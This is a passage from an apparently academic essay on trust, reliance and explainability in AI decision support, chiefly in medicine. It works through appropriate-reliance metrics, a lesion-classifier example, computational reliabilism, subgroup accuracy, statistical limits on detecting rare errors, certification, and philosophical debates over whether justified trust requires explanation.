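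How much a person trusts an AI system can differ from how much she relies on it. A doctor may trust a classifier but have no time to start it up. She may trust her own judgement more, while a less confident colleague with the same opinion of the classifier follows it every time. She may also trust it in general but think it is wrong about this patient. A person can also distrust an adviser and still decide that following the advice is her best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. The two are still related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in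 behaviour.

A single trust score may also be too crude to capture a person's attitude. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, discuss the view that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so a person can have a lot of both. For example, a doctor may expect a classifier to help and also watch closely for its mistakes. A scale from distrust to trust would probably place her in the middle, along with people who have no opinion. Visser and colleagues admit that there is little empirical work on this view, but it describes how many careful professionals treat their tools.

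### Two rates of appropriate reliance

How often people follow advice doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times. Schemmer and colleagues argue that counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice doesn't separate the advice's influence from coincidence. If a doctor and a classifier both correctly call a lesion benign, the doctor may have relied on the classifier or ignored it completely.

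Their solution is to have people answer first without the AI, then show them its advice and let them revise. Only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ are informative, and they yield two rates:

- The *switching rate* (Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance) is the share of cases in which a person who began wrong, and received right advice, switched to it.
- The *resistance rate* (in their terms, relative self-reliance) is the share of cases in which a person who began right, and received wrong advice, kept her own answer.

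Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person with perfectly appropriate reliance would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this, because some of an AI system's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

One drawback of the method is that someone who has already committed to an answer may cling to it, or may think harder than she would have if the advice had come at once. In many real jobs the advice does come at once, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study that situation. Measuring the resistance rate also requires plenty of wrong advice, and a good AI system gives little. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate and chose the cases so that it was right in only half of them. This gave them enough errors to study, but participants saw much less accurate advice than the model normally gives.

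### A hundred lesions

In a hypothetical example, a doctor assesses 100 difficult lesions, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. Alone, she assesses 65 correctly, while the classifier assesses 80 correctly. She does the exercise twice, on equally difficult sets of lesions, once with only the classifier's verdicts and once with an explanation for each verdict. When her initial answer matches the classifier's, she keeps it.

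| At the start | Cases | Right at the end, bare advice | Right at the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the classifier right | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 77 |

With explanations, her accuracy rises from 74% to 77%. Her switching rate rises from 60% (15 of 25) to 80% (20 of 25). But her resistance rate falls from 40% (4 of 10) to 20% (2 of 10), so she is half as likely to keep her answer when she is right and the classifier is wrong.

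The explanations would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy. They would also look successful in a study that measured trust by agreement, since her final answer now matches the classifier's in 93 cases instead of 86. The share of wrong advice that she accepts would show only a slight problem, rising from 16 in 20 to 18 in 20. Ten of those cases hide most of the change, because she would have been wrong in them anyway.

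The explanations haven't made her any better at picking out bad advice. With advice alone, she overrules the classifier 14 times and is right 4 times. With explanations, she overrules it 7 times and is right twice, the same proportion. Her accuracy rises only because she overrules the classifier half as often, and it is usually right when they disagree. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an explanation can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more advice. If she never overruled the classifier, she would score 80, better than in either condition.

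She can improve on the classifier's accuracy only if the errors she catches outnumber the good advice she rejects. With bare advice she catches 4 errors and rejects good advice 10 times, and with explanations she catches 2 errors and rejects good advice 5 times. If she had switched in 20 cases and resisted in 6, she would have scored 81 and beaten the classifier. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results like this, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

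Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the five extra cases she gets right because of the explanations are harmless moles she would otherwise have removed, and the two she now gets wrong are melanomas she had spotted herself. Her accuracy has risen, but few doctors would call it an improvement when five patients avoid a small operation and two go home with an untreated cancer.

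### What a study has to measure

An explanation that raises trust is therefore not necessarily a success. Visser and colleagues point out that much of the research assumes explanations should increase trust, but explanations can also reveal that an output is wrong. A study would be wrong to score the resulting loss of trust as a failure. Jacovi and Miller count warranted distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of explainable AI.

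A study of whether explanations help people use advice should compare the switching and resistance rates with and without explanations. It should give the number of cases behind each rate, since a fall from four to two could easily be chance, and say which kinds of mistake became more common. It should also report final accuracy, alongside the accuracy of the person alone and the AI system alone. To make a claim about trust as well, the researchers need to vary the quality of the model and check whether the questionnaire scores rise and fall with it.

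Few studies do all of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments selected because they measured appropriate reliance in some form. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only ten reported the switching rate and nine the resistance rate. Twenty used laypeople or crowd workers, often for tasks they had no special knowledge of. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations produced a small gain in a measure called "appropriate reliance", but cautions that this is not evidence that people had learned to tell right advice from wrong.

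Both rates also require each case to have a right answer. A lesion is either malignant or not, but a treatment plan that a chatbot drafts for a doctor may be sound in most respects, wrong about one dose and debatable elsewhere. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for this kind of output. They would first have to decide which parts of the plan count as separate pieces of advice, and then work out what the doctor would have written without the chatbot.

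## Is a good record of reliability enough to justify trust?

Philosophers who put reliability first hold that a doctor may accept a classifier's verdict because the classifier is usually right, even if nobody can explain how it reached that verdict. The position has a well-developed theory behind it and fits much of medical practice. Most of its difficulties concern the claim that the classifier is usually right. The record supporting that claim covers a particular set of cases, and somebody has to compile it before anyone else can use it.

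### Process reliabilism and computational reliabilism

*Process reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued for in 1979, is the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Someone who looks out of the window and comes to believe that it is raining has a justified belief, because eyesight is mostly right about rain. Someone who gets the same belief from a horoscope does not, even if it is raining. The person at the window needn't know how eyes work or have any evidence that eyesight is reliable.

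Durán and Nico Formanek adapted this theory to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process, however opaque that process is. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply the idea to medicine, using the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in trusting a particular dose because the program that produced it is reliable, even though the program remains opaque.

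In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and describes reliability as a system's propensity to give true outputs "across an appropriate range of cases", which is more than a track record. A person who has called five coin tosses correctly has a perfect record but no propensity to call the sixth correctly. A record is evidence of a propensity, but it can be poor evidence if it is short or comes from unusual cases.

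Computational reliabilism also requires more of the believer than Goldman did. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Goldman required only that the process be reliable, whereas Durán and Formanek want people to give reasons for thinking that it is. This seems right for a doctor, who has to decide whether to use the classifier and cannot simply hope that it is reliable. But it makes the theory less simple, because the doctor needs evidence about the classifier that the person at the window does not need about eyesight.

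### Three kinds of reliability indicator

Durán calls the contents of such a file *reliability indicators* and sorts them into three kinds.

*Technical performance* covers how well developers built and tested a system. Its indicators include accuracy, the handling of data, comparison with cases with known answers, and the past successes and failures of similar methods. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software faults. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to keep a software fault from causing a catastrophe. An investigator could have found each of these warning signs without understanding how the machine produced any particular dose.

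*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether a system fits what experts know about its subject. To show why accuracy alone is not enough, Durán uses a classifier that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. The classifier scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a system separates two groups. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán objects that what counts as a crime depends on law and social conditions, and that nothing known about crime connects it with the curve of a person's mouth.

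There is also a statistical reason for doubt. Suppose the classifier were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police used it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals. It would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in six would be a criminal. The classifier would be as accurate as it was in the laboratory, but more of the people it flagged would be innocent, because criminals are only 1% of the town and made up about 40% of the original photographs.

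Durán's remaining kind, the *social construction of reliability*, is the debate and checking that outputs go through before a scientific community accepts them. BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical literature and data for possible drugs, proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses such as herpes. The team behind the proposal agreed to be cautious with those patients, and research on the drug continued. Doctors learned from the debate which patients they should not apply the system's output to, although the system itself became no more accurate.

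Durán denies that any single indicator can guarantee reliability, but he does not settle how to weigh the indicators against each other or what to do when they conflict. Durán and Pozzi raise a related problem, which they call the "tyranny of the few". Researchers rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they have may influence their judgement too much. A hospital that has only a brochure with an accuracy figure will judge the classifier by that figure. Durán and Pozzi answer that the indicators come from independent sources, so one may reveal a fault that another does not. This helps a hospital that can obtain several indicators, but they admit that nobody knows how many would be enough.

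### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Reliabilism about medical AI rests on what *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes as a consistency argument, that doctors should judge machine learning by the standards of evidence they apply to other medical interventions. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug helped.

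London adds that plausible explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it also leads to more deaths if the model misses more disease, and London calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice".

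The comparison with drugs sets a high standard for AI. Regulators approve a drug for stated uses after trials that measure patient outcomes. Developers often test a classifier only on stored images, which shows whether its labels are right but not whether patients do better when doctors use it. London accepts this and wants AI systems to be tested in trials against standard care, approved only for the tasks they have passed, and rechecked as clinical conditions change. His argument therefore supports relying on opaque systems that have gone through something like a drug trial, but not buying a classifier because of one accuracy figure.

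One of London's examples shows why the task matters. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The low score was correct as a forecast of who would die under the usual care, but a doctor who used it to decide who could do without intensive care might have killed people. London concludes that users should restrict a system to the exact decision it was tested for.

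Some critics reply that a record shows only that a system tends to be right, whereas a doctor needs a justification for this particular verdict. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan answers that an interpretation of the algorithm may not provide one. She compares it to asking a person why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired (quoted in Pedeferri 2021, a summary with the same title). The reply could be completely accurate without giving any reason to think the answer is correct. Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or freedom from discrimination, and that they should look for the best way to get that. For example, a hospital could check whether the classifier treats patients of different races equally well by comparing its error rates for each group.

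Krishnan is persuasive about explanations that only trace a cause, but it doesn't follow that a record of reliability can do everything a justification does. A good record can give the doctor a reason to believe the verdict and still leave her unable to tell whether this patient is an exception.

### Testing what a model does

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) makes the more radical claim that being able to test an AI system by running it at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while interpretability is neither.

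The argument starts from Jacovi and Miller's idea that people trust a model to keep a particular contract. Deciding whether to trust it then means estimating a probability:

P(the model keeps the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls the evidence *behaviour certificates*. Each one pairs a finding with a conclusion about what the model will do. A test on new images might support the conclusion that the model will be right about nine similar images in ten. Someone who can run the model on any input can collect such evidence for any contract about its behaviour without looking inside. Shen argues that looking inside a complicated system would not be enough anyway. Programmers test their software even when they can read every line of it, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about bugs in a program he had proved correct but never tried.

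If trust is a prediction of behaviour, as Shen defines it, then unlimited access to a model's behaviour must be enough for trust. But no hospital can run a classifier on every photograph its doctors will ever take. Shen acknowledges that testing may take enormous effort, and that people often have to infer what a model will do in cases they haven't tried. Knowing how the model works can help them do this. In one of Shen's examples, researchers find that an image model uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. They can then predict that it will misclassify a picture of a spoon without sauce, even if no test image showed one.

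Shen rates certificates on a five-point scale for correctness, relevance to the contract and ease of understanding. A certificate can be incorrect because its conclusion goes beyond its evidence. For example, developers tested early medical models on patients from one hospital and wrongly concluded that the models would do well at another.

### Reliable for which patients?

Suppose this time that 900 of the classifier's 1,000 test images came from light-skinned patients and 100 from dark-skinned patients.

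| Patients | Images | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 900 | 837 | 93% |
| Dark skin | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The company can truthfully say that its classifier is 90% accurate. A doctor with mostly light-skinned patients will find it slightly more accurate. For the patient with the dark patch on his forearm, the evidence suggests an error rate of 37%, nearly four times what his doctor would expect from the company's figure. In a clinic where nine patients in ten have dark skin, his doctor should expect the classifier to be right about 66% of the time. The classifier is the same in both clinics, but the company's figure is an average over a different mix of patients from hers.

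The figure for patients as similar as possible to the doctor's own is not always the best one to use. It is the most relevant to her patient but also the least certain, because narrower groups contain fewer cases. With 100 images of dark skin, the classifier's true accuracy for such patients could plausibly lie between 53% and 72%. If only 12 of those images showed the sole of the foot, and the classifier was right about 7 of them, the plausible range for such lesions would be 32% to 81%.

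Philosophers know a version of this as the generality problem for reliabilism. Any belief results from many processes at once, such as "using this classifier", "using it on dark skin" and "using it on dark skin in poor light", and each may have a different reliability. Durán's definition requires an appropriate range of cases but gives no rule for choosing one. It would be sensible to measure reliability separately for different groups only where there is some reason to expect a difference, and to collect enough cases in each. Skin colour clearly qualifies, because it affects how a lesion stands out in a photograph.

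Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and he thinks this explains what happened to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although Durán notes that reporters found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong, since local doctors may have different drugs available or follow different guidelines. But a hospital in Copenhagen could not assume from the American record that the system would be reliable there.

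Reliability can vary with the user as well as the patient. Schmidt and Blatt point out that a person's belief depends on how they interpret an output as well as on the computer. They describe a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A beginner may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. The same output is then part of a reliable process for the second user but not for the first. So a test of the classifier alone doesn't show how often doctors who use it will reach the right diagnosis.

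### Rare and grave mistakes

Durán and Pozzi imagine a system that diagnoses cancer and nearly always agrees with human specialists. One day it declares a patient with cancer healthy. Under computational reliabilism, the system is still reliable, because one mistake hardly affects how often it is right. Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors may keep relying on it or should first reconsider the conditions in which it operates. Humphreys had already described errors that are too few to matter statistically but serious for the people affected.

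One difficulty is that an accuracy score counts a missed melanoma the same as a needless biopsy. Reporting missed cancers and false alarms separately would show a doctor how often the system makes each error.

Schmidt and Blatt go further and argue that how reliable a process must be depends on what is at stake. Without some such standard, a system described as right "most of the time" could be right only 51% of the time. They illustrate the role of stakes with a well-known example from epistemology. A man sees long queues at his bank on a Friday and goes home, remembering that it opens on Saturdays. If the worst that can happen is a small fine, many people would say he knows that the bank will be open. If a missed deposit would be disastrous, they may say that he doesn't know until he has checked, even though his evidence is the same. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect knowledge,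 but either way, a hospital should demand stronger evidence before relying on a cancer test than before relying on a program for booking appointments.

Strong evidence about rare mistakes is hard to get. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 300 independent cases and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

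(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

So the perfect record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that used the system on 100,000 patients a year would see about 1,000 mistakes. A system that errs on average once in 200 cases would have more than a one-in-five chance of passing the test without a mistake. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

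The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use. The hospital learns much less from 300 photographs of 30 patients than from photographs of 300 patients, because whatever makes one picture of a mole easy probably makes the next one easy too. If the test contains no dark-skinned patients, adding 30,000 light-skinned ones will not show how the system performs on dark skin.

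### Records of general-purpose models

A lesion classifier has one task and normally classifies the same photograph the same way each time. General-purpose models do many tasks, and their answers can vary from one attempt to the next. Shen treats AI systems as deterministic because developers can fix the random numbers a model uses. But a doctor who asks a chatbot a question usually cannot control those numbers.

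This makes a single accuracy figure ambiguous. It may be the share of questions that a model gets right on one try, or the share it gets right on all of several tries. If a model has a 97% chance of success each time it attempts a question, and the attempts are independent, it will get five attempts in a row right only 86% of the time.

The gap between the two scores depends on whether the model fails on the same questions each time. If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, it scores 97% on both tests. If its failures vary from one try to the next, its stricter score will be much lower. The single-try score is a reasonable guide for a user who needs one answer, but the stricter score is better for someone who needs the right answer every time she asks, or who tried the model once and was impressed.

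Small changes to an input can also cause errors. Shen gives the example of a picture that a model classifies correctly until someone rotates it. Success at one task may also be poor evidence of success at another, so a model that predicts accurately can still do badly on a test of fairness. Because models often rely on shortcuts that work in training but fail elsewhere, Shen advises people to start with low expectations of a model and raise them only on evidence.

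The range problem is harder for general-purpose models. Testers who think of skin colour can separate a classifier's results by it, but people can word a request to a general-purpose model in countless ways, and testers may not know which differences matter. A record that developers compile with one wording of a task may therefore not hold when customers use another. More testing is still the remedy, with many wordings and with each new version of the model, but the number of conditions grows much faster than anyone can test them.

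### Justified beliefs and justified actions

Doctors can disagree about how to act on even a very reliable prediction. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would think it safer to give antibiotics at once, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. All of them can be justified in believing the prediction. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify trusting a result but is not enough to justify acting on it.

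*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, a paper from Google, makes a similar distinction. It argues that people who use machine learning generally adopt reliabilism without saying so, and that reliability cannot provide the moral justification that some uses of a system require. An organisation needs robust human processes around the outputs to provide that justification, and the paper calls these processes a moral "wrapper". A wrapper for the lesion classifier might include a second opinion on doubtful cases, a way for patients to challenge a diagnosis, and a named person who answers for mistakes.

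These points count against relying on accuracy alone to justify introducing a system. A very accurate classifier could still be wrong to use, for instance if patients never agreed to it. But none of this refutes reliabilism as an account of when to believe an output, and Durán and Jongsma defend it while accepting the point about action.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that reliability is not always enough when doctors and patients make decisions together. Holm describes a "Validation View", on which a doctor may use an opaque system's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. Suppose such a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this operation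 should give better results than the alternatives. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but thinks that this woman also needs an explanation of the recommendation.

She needs more than an accuracy figure, but some of what she needs is information about the treatments, such as how long and how well women like her have lived after each one. Trials could provide that without any explanation of the system. She would also need to know which outcome the system uses to rank treatments, since a ranking by years of life may not suit someone who cares more about avoiding pain.

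### Who can check the record?

A patient can't examine the classifier's test data, and most doctors have neither the time nor the training to do so. Even Shen's freedom to run the model would be of limited use to a doctor, because testing it would require hundreds of lesions whose true diagnoses were already known. Computational reliabilism requires reasons to think that a system is reliable, and most users have to get those reasons from someone else.

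Schmidt and Blatt think that reasons to trust a system should come from certifiers, meaning institutions that test systems against recognised standards while other experts oversee their work. Their example is KIARA, a research project that builds robots for emergencies such as dirty bombs. A police officer who sends one of these robots into a suspected bomb laboratory depends on software written by possibly hundreds of developers, whose work she cannot check. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects and may mislead her if the source is, for example, a contaminated room. A certifier would therefore have to examine the officer's training as well as the robot.

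Certifiers would also need a *construction model*, Schmidt and Blatt's term for a list of a system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Relying on a record therefore still requires openness about how a system works, although the certifier needs the details more than the user does. Durán and Jongsma similarly concede that transparency can be another indicator of reliability.

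If the officer trusts the robot because of a certificate, her belief is only as reliable as the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt think such trust is usually justified in liberal democracies, where free speech lets the public expose misconduct. This seems optimistic for a field as new as AI certification. Lift certifiers have agreed standards and long experience of accidents, while people who evaluate the most capable AI models are still working out what to test.

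Certifying a lesion classifier would be more familiar, because medicine already has institutions of this kind. Durán and Pozzi note that authorised bodies, such as the FDA in the United States and the EMA in the European Union, must independently test a new drug before it is approved. Schmidt and Blatt think that certifiers of AI systems should sometimes run something like a clinical trial too. They also note that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires technical documentation for general-purpose AI. A certifier could not learn from documents alone how often the classifier misses cancers on dark skin, so it would need the trial as well.

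A useful certificate must also state what the certifier tested. Shen describes a developer and a user who have seen different evidence about the same system. They agree that it is accurate, but the user is less confident that it is fair and decides not to use it. A pass mark alone would not settle their disagreement, because it would not show whether the certifier had tested for fairness. Shen recommends presenting such evidence both in precise terms for other developers and in plain language for everyone else.

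The assessor's working terms also matter. If the company chooses the test cases, or the assessor needs its permission to publish, every statement in the certificate may be true but cover only cases where the product performs well. The doctor with the lesion classifier needs an assessor who can test it on new images of skin like her patient's and is free to publish the result even if the company objects.

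## Does justified trust also require an explanation?

Suppose an independent assessor tests the lesion classifier on 500 new images of dark skin, finds it right 93% of the time and publishes the result. The doctor now has good evidence that it is accurate for patients like hers. She still doesn't know why it labelled this patch benign, and many people would say she must know this before she can trust it. The OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters* states that "trust is built on understanding."

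### Baron, Fan and Robertson

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the common view is wrong about any trust it makes sense to have in an AI system. The argument has four premises:

- Some kinds of trust require goodwill or a moral commitment from the trusted party, and these plausibly need an explanation.
- These kinds of trust are not appropriate for AI.
- More modest kinds of trust, which add less to reliance, are appropriate for AI.
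- The modest kinds do not need an explanation.

Baron explained the reasoning in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme The Philosopher's Zone. Suppose you trust a friend to look after your cat, and you believe she will do it out of goodwill towards you. You can't reasonably believe that without some idea of why she acts as she does. The same would be true if you trusted an AI system in this way. But Baron thinks today's systems have no minds capable of goodwill, so it is a mistake to trust them in this way, however well anyone can explain them.

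The modest kinds of trust include Nguyen's unquestioning attitude and Nickel's grant of discretionary authority. Baron imagines someone who finds an alien device that recommends recipes, and over time the recipes turn out to suit the finder's taste very well. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, yet the finder can reasonably rely on it and stop wondering whether it will work. Baron accepts that people rely on a system more easily when they know someone can explain it, but this only makes explanation helpful for trust rather than necessary.

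Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). As Robertson describes the disagreement in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning enough relevant experience of the system to support a prediction. Fan holds that the system's opacity disqualifies it as an object of trust. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Fan can accept everything Baron says about goodwill, because they disagree over whether modest trust in an unexplainable system can be appropriate.

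One could defend Fan's position by arguing that opacity weakens the inference from past success to future success. If nobody knows why the recipe device has worked, nobody knows whether it will still work when the finder moves to a country with different ingredients. That is a fair worry, but more testing can answer it, and it would have applied equally to aspirin for most of the drug's history. The other defence would be to identify something that trust requires but reliance doesn't, and that opacity removes. Goodwill doesn't qualify, since Baron has already set aside the kinds of trust that depend on it. So Baron and Robertson seem to have the stronger argument. But even if trust doesn't generally require an explanation, an explanation can still be the best evidence a doctor has in a particular case, for instance if it shows that the classifier is responding to a ruler in the photograph.

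In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) questions the comparison with aspirin. A doctor who prescribes aspirin may not know how it works, but she can say why she chose it for this patient. A diagnosis is also a decision, and doctors normally have reasons for their diagnoses that colleagues can assess. Buijsman thinks that if a classifier makes the diagnosis, it should be compared with the doctor's decision, not with the drug. London could answer that the doctor does have a reason to accept the label, because the classifier classifies 93% of such lesions correctly. That is a reason to believe the label, but it gives a colleague who disagrees with the diagnosis very little to discuss.

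### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi (2022) conclude in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that explanations don't add to a user's justified trust. They start from the idea that trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring, so a parent who phones the babysitter every ten minutes relies on her but doesn't trust her much.

Trust of this kind can be foolish, so Ferrario and Loi add two conditions. The user must have a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, which they take to mean reliable. And the system's actual trustworthiness must cause that belief, as in the account of warranted trust by Jacovi, Miller and their colleagues. Ferrario and Loi give the example of four doctors. An experienced doctor has learned the system's error patterns, justifiably believes that it is reliable and hardly monitors it. A careful doctor also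 thinks well of the system but checks its outputs for obvious errors. An enthusiast doesn't check the outputs, but only because colleagues praised the system or its interface is pleasant to use. A sceptic started the job a few days ago, has no view about the system and checks everything. Only the experienced doctor has this kind of trust and meets both conditions.

To foster trust, an explanation would therefore have to help justify the belief that the system is reliable, and that belief would have to lead the user to monitor the system less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do either. A coloured overlay on one photograph doesn't show how often the classifier is right, and tests can measure that without any explanation. A doctor who studies the overlay to decide whether to accept a result is monitoring the classifier, so on this definition she is trusting it less, though she may be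 using it sensibly.

They consider the objection that developers can use explanations to find and fix faults before the system reaches a hospital. They reply that the doctor's trust then depends on the reliability of the improved model, which the developers still have to establish by testing. It makes no difference to her whether the developers found the fault through an explanation or by luck.

This seems right about developers but too strict about users. Suppose the doctor studies the overlays for her first 200 patients and finds that the classifier makes mistakes when hair covers the lesion. After that, she checks its results only in those cases. The classifier is no more reliable than before, but the explanations have helped justify her monitoring it less. Ferrario and Loi's own example of an experienced doctor who has discussed the system's "internal logic in-depth" with its engineers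 looks similar.

The second half of their account concerns the patient, who relies on a doctor using the classifier. This pair can be more or less reliable than the classifier alone. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a classifier that is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. He sees from an explanation that the pixels that counted most lie far from the lesion, so he concludes that the classifier has probably made a mistake and follows his own judgement. If explanations often help doctors recognise when not to trust the classifier, they make the pair more reliable and give patients better reason to trust it without checking.

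Ferrario and Loi accept that whether explanations help in this way is an empirical question. Explanations could also just make a doctor overrule a classifier less often, as in the example of the hundred lesions. Ferrario and Loi suggest that patients can meanwhile use explainability as a proxy for the reliability of the doctor and AI together, because data on how well particular doctors work with AI are scarce and hospitals are unlikely to publish them. But explainability is a useful proxy only if it correlates with this reliability, and nobody can tell whether it does without data on such pairs.

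### Can a doctor trust a verdict and examine it too?

While Ferrario and Loi ask whether explanations lead to trust, Narayanan and Tan (2023), in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, ask how trusting a system affects the way people use its explanations. Explanations improve decisions only if decision-makers read them critically, which takes a deliberative attitude. Following Nguyen, they describe trust as an attitude that disposes people to put questions about a system's reliability out of mind. Policies that call for AI to be both explainable and trusted therefore call for the same person to adopt two incompatible attitudes to the same system.

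In one of Narayanan and Tan's cases, a clinician called Zoe uses a system that helps her prescribe. If she helped develop it and thinks it suits her needs, she is even more likely to stop questioning it. If she does, explanations will still appear on her screen and the hospital may still count her as the system's human overseer, but she will no longer be scrutinising it. Narayanan and Tan add that explanations may still be useful in other ways, such as for tracing the cause of a harmful malfunction.

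The two attitudes conflict only if they concern the same question at the same time. A doctor can rely on a classifier for ordinary moles without deliberating, but deliberate carefully about lesions on the sole of the foot. She can also trust it from Monday to Thursday and review a sample of its results on Friday. The argument also doesn't apply to trust as Lee and See define it, since someone can expect help from a machine while monitoring it.

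Still, it identifies a problem for any hospital that wants the same tired doctor to be at ease trusting the system and constantly vigilant for its errors. Narayanan and Tan suggest that organisations could give the two jobs to different people. A reviewer might study explanations for a sample of cases each week while doctors act on the system's verdicts. But the reviewer never meets the patient, so may not know that the dark patch appeared a month ago.

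### Science with opaque models

Scientists have a similar problem, because they depend on results that they can't check. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that science therefore requires trust between scientists, and that opaque AI undermines it. Suppose an astronomer uses an AI system to sort a million images of galaxies. Her colleagues can't trust the system, because it can't take responsibility. They also can't rationally trust her to vouch for the sorting, because she can't say what each classification was based on. Koskinen thinks that explanations produced afterwards don't help, because they don't give other researchers everything they need to judge whether the result is valid.

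Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that this standard would rule out trust in human scientists too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan and cite her training and record. But she can't guarantee that nothing else influenced her, since much of her thinking is opaque to her. If her reasons are good enough for her colleagues, an opaque model's highlighted features, training details and accuracy could in principle be good enough as well.

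Peters requires more than reliability. For scientists to trust the developers of an opaque model, the developers must make sure it is accurate, have experts validate it, design it with scientists from the field, and keep monitoring it. They must also supply explanations that are understandable, plausible, consistent and faithful enough for the study in question. Developers can test an explanation by masking the features it highlights and seeing whether the model's performance drops, or by checking whether several explanation methods pick out the same features. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) likewise proposes agreement between methods as a good criterion for a trustworthy explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods rely on the same assumption, because they may then all be wrong in the same way.

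Peters also thinks that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so some uncertainty about a model's workings would reduce trust without destroying it.

The comparison with human minds is a reason not to demand complete transparency, but it doesn't show that models and scientists are equivalent. Colleagues can ask the neuroradiologist new questions and hold her to her answers in later cases. They also know from their own experience roughly how people misread scans, and have much less experience of how models do. Peters's position is somewhere between Koskinen's and Baron's, requiring some explanation but not a full one.

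### Outputs that people can check

The value of an explanation may depend on whether the user can check the output in another way. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, separates outputs that someone can verify independently from outputs that nobody can. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right. But no test will show whether a system has picked the best candidate for a job, because reasonable people disagree about what makes a candidate good. Even if the person hired does well, a rejected candidate might have done better.

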